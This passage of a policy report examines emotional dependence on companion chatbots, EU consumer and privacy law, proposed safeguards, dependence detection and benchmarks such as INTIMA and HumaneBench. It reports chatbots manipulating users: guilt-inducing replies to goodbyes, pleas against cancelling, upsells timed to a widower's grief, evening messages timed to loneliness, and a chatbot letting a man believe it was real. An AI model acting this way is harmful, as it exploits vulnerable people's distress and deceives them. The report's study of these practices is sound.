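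Courts normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer. The directive makes an exception for a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect on that group, the court considers the group's average member instead. A company that advertised a companion chatbot to shy people would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them using it. The 2021 guidance also accepts that vulnerability can depend on the situation. This approach suits dependence on a chatbot better than a fixed list of groups does, because dependence can grow with use.

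Two of the directive's tests for aggressive selling fit chatbots closely. One concerns a trader who knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Piet's bereavement could be such a misfortune. The company might reply that no employee knew of it, although its software had stored the fact and used it to time the offers. A court would have to decide whether information stored by the chatbot counts as the company's knowledge. The other test concerns burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. A chatbot character's pleas not to cancel might be such an obstacle, especially if the subscriber has to read several before she can reach the cancel button.

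National authorities enforce the directive, and consumers can seek compensation or end the contract.

### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

The best-known European action against a companion app used privacy law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking ages even though it said minors could not use Replika. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

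Italian law allows a company to challenge such a fine in court or settle by paying half. Either way, the decision does little to protect lonely adults. The authority had mentioned fragile users in 2023, but it did not fine Luka for making users dependent or for selling upgrades during intimate conversations. With a proper legal basis, a clear privacy policy and a working age check, Luka could have offered older adults the same companion without changing how it worked.

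### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has been preparing a law that could deal with such designs directly. In October 2024 it published a review of EU consumer law, estimating that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It identified dark patterns, addictive design, hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and personalised selling that exploits people's vulnerabilities. From July to October 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act to address these problems, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

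The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text of any proposal, which often takes more than a year. Companies then usually get time to adapt. Much of the political pressure concerns children. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for action on addictive design and companion chatbots in a resolution on protecting minors online.

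The act would help Piet and Daniel most if it banned selling timed to a customer's distress, whatever the cause. Piet would then not have to prove that his grief came from his age, or Daniel that he was disabled.

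## Which safeguards could change the design of these chatbots?

Even a ban on selling to people in distress would leave companies to decide how a chatbot says goodbye, when it messages users first and what feelings it claims to have. Researchers and campaigners have proposed safeguards for each of these decisions. Each safeguard can be judged by which mechanism it interrupts, whether anyone has tested it and what drawbacks it has for the user. The safeguard lawmakers have adopted most widely, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, does poorly on the first two criteria for most users.

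### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A reminder that a chatbot is an AI can correct users who believe it is human, but few do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a public policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and a third also saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

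Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. Among people who had read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably failed because at least 98% of every group already knew that they had talked to an AI. These were short conversations about politics with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the figures don't apply to companionship. Labels on companion apps would probably fail for the same reason, though, because most people who download one know that the companion is an AI.

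In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human can also do harm. Someone with social anxiety might disclose more and become more attached if reminded that nobody is there to judge them. An isolated person might feel lonelier if reminded that their only source of support isn't a person. They also warn that reminders could lead to suicidal thoughts about joining the chatbot, citing a young person's final message. They didn't test reminders, and one message is weak evidence of a general danger. But the states that require a reminder every three hours had no better evidence that it reduces dependence.

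Reminders make the most sense for people who may not know or remember what they are talking to, but these studies provide little evidence about this group. If Meta's chatbot had answered honestly each time Thongbue Wongbandue asked whether it was real, he would have had the truth when he was in doubt. Such answers also don't interrupt users who never ask.

People who know that a chatbot is software may still believe that it feels something for them, so the statement "I am an AI" doesn't correct that belief. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who talked to friendlier chatbots for a month believed somewhat more strongly that AI is conscious than those who talked to colder ones.

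One safeguard suggested by the politics experiment is to tell users what the chatbot is designed to do. Ruth, the invented widow whose chatbot plays a man called Sam, might read that the app sends morning greetings because people who receive them keep subscribing. She might then find Sam less comforting, since participants who read the chatbot's instructions rated it 5 points colder. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of disclosure could fade with repetition and that a company could describe the chatbot's purpose misleadingly. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

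### Claims of feeling and unprompted messages

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) recommends that chatbots simulate emotion only for users who choose it. The British trial comes closest to testing this. In that trial, friendlier chatbots increased attachment without improving people's health. Participants also found the friendlier versions no more helpful, and they gradually came to like the colder ones.

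A chatbot can also be too cold. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the month, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. In De Freitas's experiments, a warm companion also relieved loneliness far more than an unemotional assistant. The British trial changed several kinds of friendliness at once, so it can't show whether claims of feeling caused the attachment. A sensible next test would compare a chatbot that says "that sounds hard" with one that also says "I missed you".

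Limiting a chatbot's memory looks less promising. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to participants' earlier conversations, and this made little difference to attachment. If Sam couldn't remember Ruth's late husband, Tom, Ruth would probably enjoy their conversations less but find it no easier to stop talking to Sam.

Some experts favour unprompted messages, though no published trial appears to have isolated their effect. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review, found four articles suggesting that chatbots should contact users first, for example with reminders. A reminder about eye drops may help Ruth, but a message sent because she has been silent for three days is more likely to help the company. Companies could let users choose the times and subjects of messages, and stop using absence or distress as a trigger. This would end the Friday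 messages to Daniel, the invented 29-year-old who avoids his colleagues. But someone too depressed to open the app would hear nothing from it.

### Leaving, cancelling and spending

The evidence is stronger for requiring chatbots to accept a goodbye. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people left sooner after a plain goodbye than after a manipulative reply, and the teasing hint did not increase their enjoyment. Such a rule would therefore block a known tactic with almost no loss to the user.

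Deciding when a chatbot should let a conversation end is harder if nobody has said goodbye. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he had felt down, talked to his companion chatbot and felt better. The chatbot then asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to keep talking. Shi and colleagues suggest letting users say at the start whether they want to vent or get another perspective, and asking fewer follow-up questions of those who want to vent. Nobody has yet shown that this shortens unwanted conversations.

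Joshi and colleagues also recommend simple ways to leave, usage summaries, and a ban on using emotional attachment to sell things. The simplest design for cancellation is a button outside the conversation, so that subscribers never have to tell the character they are leaving.

Spending limits would do more for Piet, the hypothetical Dutch widower who spent €9,000 in ten months on late-night calls. Suppose the app had prompted him one afternoon to set a monthly limit and he had chosen €100. If any increase took two days to take effect, he could have spent at most €1,000 over those ten months, unless he still wanted a higher limit two days after requesting it. The delay matters because the company made its offers when he was grieving. A limit wouldn't help someone who has forgotten a €15 subscription, but it might help to send them a yearly notice with the total paid and a choice to continue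 or cancel.

### Prompts towards other people

A chatbot could encourage users to see other people, which might keep it from replacing human contact. Professional guidance supports this. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned against relying on chatbots in place of qualified professionals and called for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence. The review of recommendations for mental health chatbots proposes that users name a trusted emergency contact and that chatbots help people find human company and care.

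Research supports the aim of more contact with people better than it supports having chatbots suggest it. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which texting a peer eased students' loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but the researchers supplied the peer. A chatbot that tells an 80-year-old to call a friend doesn't supply someone to call. Zhao and colleagues also found that people had more contact with others during a break from AI, but they didn't test suggestions from a chatbot.

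Prompting someone to seek support from other people can hurt them if it is badly judged. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. She had also followed the chatbot's advice to talk to others about her problems, and said that it had helped her. Shi and colleagues suggest that when older adults turn to a chatbot to avoid bothering anyone, the chatbot should acknowledge this and offer them a choice. At midnight, Sam could ask Ruth whether she would like a reminder to ring her niece after breakfast. Daniel would probably find a suggestion to ask one colleague to lunch more useful than general advice to see more people.

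### Detecting emotional dependence

Companies could reserve stronger safeguards for users who seem dependent, if they could identify those users. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 114 conversations from Replika and Character.AI for 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. They then asked three language models to find the same behaviours. The models met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one configuration.

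They never detected the other two: users saying they don't need to talk to other people, and users compulsively returning to the chatbot. Both are closely tied to emotional dependence, but the conversations contained only six examples of the two combined. A company could look for compulsive returns in its login records, which the researchers mostly lacked.

Detecting dependent users is much harder when there are few of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 users, 2% of whom are dependent, and its detector has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of dependent users) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of everyone else). The detector flags 1,600 of the 2,000 dependent users and misses 400. It also wrongly flags 4,900 of the other 98,000 users, so only about one in four of its 6,500 flags is correct.

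The same detector looks far better or worse depending on how common dependence is:

| Dependent users in 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 150 (0.15%) | 120 | 30 | about 4,990 | 2% |

The first row resembles Nguyen and colleagues' tests of their models, which used one message showing a behaviour for every four without it. In the full set of conversations, only about 1.4% of people's messages showed them turning to the chatbot for comfort in a way that suggested dependence. The researchers caution that they haven't tested how often the flags would be right when a behaviour is this rare.

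The last row uses OpenAI's estimate, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. That would be at least 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. Attachment isn't the same as dependence, and the share may be much higher on a companion app, so a detector that works on one product could be nearly useless on another.

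Whether one correct flag in four is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot only asks flagged users what they think before giving its own advice, the 4,900 people it flagged by mistake lose a few seconds. If the company phones their emergency contacts, it needlessly alarms thousands of families. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, and that an automated flag alone should never justify a drastic one. Even a correct flag doesn't establish harm. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but the researchers could see harm connected to the chatbot in only 10.5%.

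### Protecting everyone or only people at risk

To detect dependence, a company has to analyse the conversations that people most want to keep private. It would also have to infer or ask whether users are older, impaired or anxious in order to give them special protection. Some of its guesses would be insulting. Software that looks for garbled messages might flag a man with dyslexia as having dementia and miss a confused woman who dictates fluent sentences.

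Correct guesses may be more dangerous than wrong ones. A safety team could use a label such as "lonely, anxious after 10 p.m." to protect a user, but a sales team could use it to target the same person. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could keep such signals as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. A new owner could also acquire them, and the Character.AI sale showed that risk scores can be stored in the same records as the chats. A company could reduce the danger by analysing messages on the user's own device, deleting the result after use and barring its marketing staff from seeing it, though users would still have to trust the company to do so.

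Rules that protect every user avoid most of these problems. Users don't have to prove they are 65 or socially anxious to get an honest answer, a plain goodbye or a working cancel button. The rules also protect people without a diagnosis, such as Wongbandue, and users who don't need them lose little.

More burdensome safeguards are harder to impose on everyone. Requiring every customer to get a relative's approval for purchases would humiliate many capable adults to protect a few. Shi and colleagues argue against a single design for all users because older people's concerns about dignity and privacy affect what support they will accept. Companies could act on this without guessing who is old. An app could offer everyone larger notices, a spending limit or alerts to a chosen person, and let each user decide. People who most need these options may never turn them on, so the app should ask about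 them during set-up and make the least burdensome ones the default. Someone who later develops dementia would then already have a spending limit.

### A duty of loyalty

Rules about particular designs can quickly become outdated. If a law bans guilt-inducing goodbyes, software that learns from users' reactions may end up using curiosity to keep them talking instead. Some legal scholars therefore want a general duty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would prohibit companies entrusted with people's information from using it, or designing their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. A related duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Data Care Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2018, would have imposed versions of both duties on online services, but Congress didn't pass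 it.

A duty of loyalty would forbid some practices that a disclosure rule would allow. Daniel's chatbot, which charges by the minute, could tell him plainly that it messages him on evenings when he has avoided people, because he talks longer then. He might still reply because he is lonely, and the company would go on exploiting him despite having disclosed the practice. A duty of loyalty would prevent this timing. The company could still charge him, just as lawyers charge the clients to whom they owe loyalty.

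A user's interests are hard to determine. Ruth may want to talk to Sam for an hour at midnight and wish the next morning that she had slept. Daniel might say that he wants more friends and also that he wants to be left alone. A company with a broad duty to serve their best interests might refuse to talk to either of them and claim that it was being loyal. It would also have good reason to choose the most profitable interpretation of their interests.

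A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems by forbidding a company to profit from a design that it knows, or ought to know, works against the user's stated wishes or leaves her worse off. A court could ask whether the company kept Ruth awake after she said good night because longer chats earned it more, without having to decide how much companionship is ideal for her. Cases without a stated wish would remain difficult, and companies couldn't always predict how a court would rule.

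Another objection, which Lina Khan and David Pozen raised to an earlier proposal of this kind, is that a company's directors already have duties to shareholders, who may profit from the designs that harm users. A statute could put users first when the two groups' interests conflict, but the company would still make money by testing the limits of that duty, so someone outside the company would need to be able to check its conduct.

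### What benchmarks and audits measure

Outsiders can already test much of what chatbots write. For the benchmark *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) assembled 368 messages like those people send to companion chatbots, including one telling the chatbot that it alone truly understands the writer. Across four language models, replies that encouraged companionship were much more common than replies that set boundaries. Many of the messages would be harmless in real life, though, and one warm reply doesn't show how a chatbot behaves after a month of use.

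*CompanionBench*, by Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), tests chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who reveals more only if the chatbot earns her trust. In one example, a woman fears she will lose control of her life if she marries. The warmest-sounding reply tells her that such nerves are normal and that the couple will be happy, and she stops confiding. Among the 28 systems tested, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was to offer warmth in place of real support. Companies could learn a good deal from these results about how to improve their companions. But language models judged the conversations, so a high score doesn't show that a lonely person would be better off.

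A general model's test results also don't show that a companion chatbot built on it is safe. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the HumaneBench test gave 15 models 800 prompts about subjects such as unhealthy attachment. Most became harmful when the testers instructed them to disregard users' well-being, and only four behaved about as well as before. Companies that make companion chatbots add their own hidden instructions, so auditors need to test the finished app.

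Outside researchers have examined some companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the screens and menus of five popular apps and found many dark patterns and game-like rewards. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) produced 1,674 dialogues between Replika and simulated users. But according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), no earlier repeatable method had measured the safety of different companion products under identical conditions. Outside testers also can't see which replies a company's software rejected or how it treats users who have subscribed for two years, but an auditor with legal access to those records could.

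MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents results in a form ordinary buyers can read, including an "AI Nutrition Label" for each model. A label for a companion chatbot should also report what happens to its users. Companies could publish how many people tried to cancel but stayed, how much the highest-spending 1% pay, and how both figures differ by age. They could also turn off unprompted messages for a random 5% of users and compare loneliness between the two groups three months later. A regulator or an independent auditor should choose the measures, because companies would probably choose flattering ones.

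### What companies have changed

OpenAI has done some of this testing itself. In October 2025, it published a new test of whether ChatGPT's replies might encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of the default model. Such a test is useful because it can catch this problem before a new model is released. But OpenAI wrote the policy that defined a bad reply, and a language model graded the replies. HumaneBench provides some outside support, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the four models that held steady. Neither test followed real users to see whether they became less dependent.

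OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Because users choose the contact, the company doesn't need to guess who is vulnerable, but the feature doesn't help people who have no one to name. Among companion apps, Character.AI's best-known change was to stop open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, which didn't affect adults. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells remains the clearest outside check on how companion apps treat users who want to leave. There appears to be no published repeat of the audit showing whether the five apps have since changed how they respond to goodbyes.

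### Conditions that buyers can set

Care providers and public agencies can refuse to buy products that lack these safeguards, even without a law requiring them. A care home could require a supplier to let staff test how the chatbot responds when someone says goodbye or asks "Are you real?" before any resident uses it. The contract could ban advertising and sales to residents, forbid the supplier to reuse their conversations, and require it to delete those conversations when the contract ends. It could also set out what happens to residents if the supplier shuts down or changes a character they have grown attached to.

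A fixed fee per resident would also give the supplier no reason to prolong conversations, as long as the care home doesn't base renewal on hours of use. The home could instead ask residents how lonely they feel and count how often they join activities, with someone other than the supplier collecting the data. Small suppliers may struggle to pay for audits, so several agencies could share one. These measures would not cover the much larger number of older people who confide in a general assistant in their own homes.
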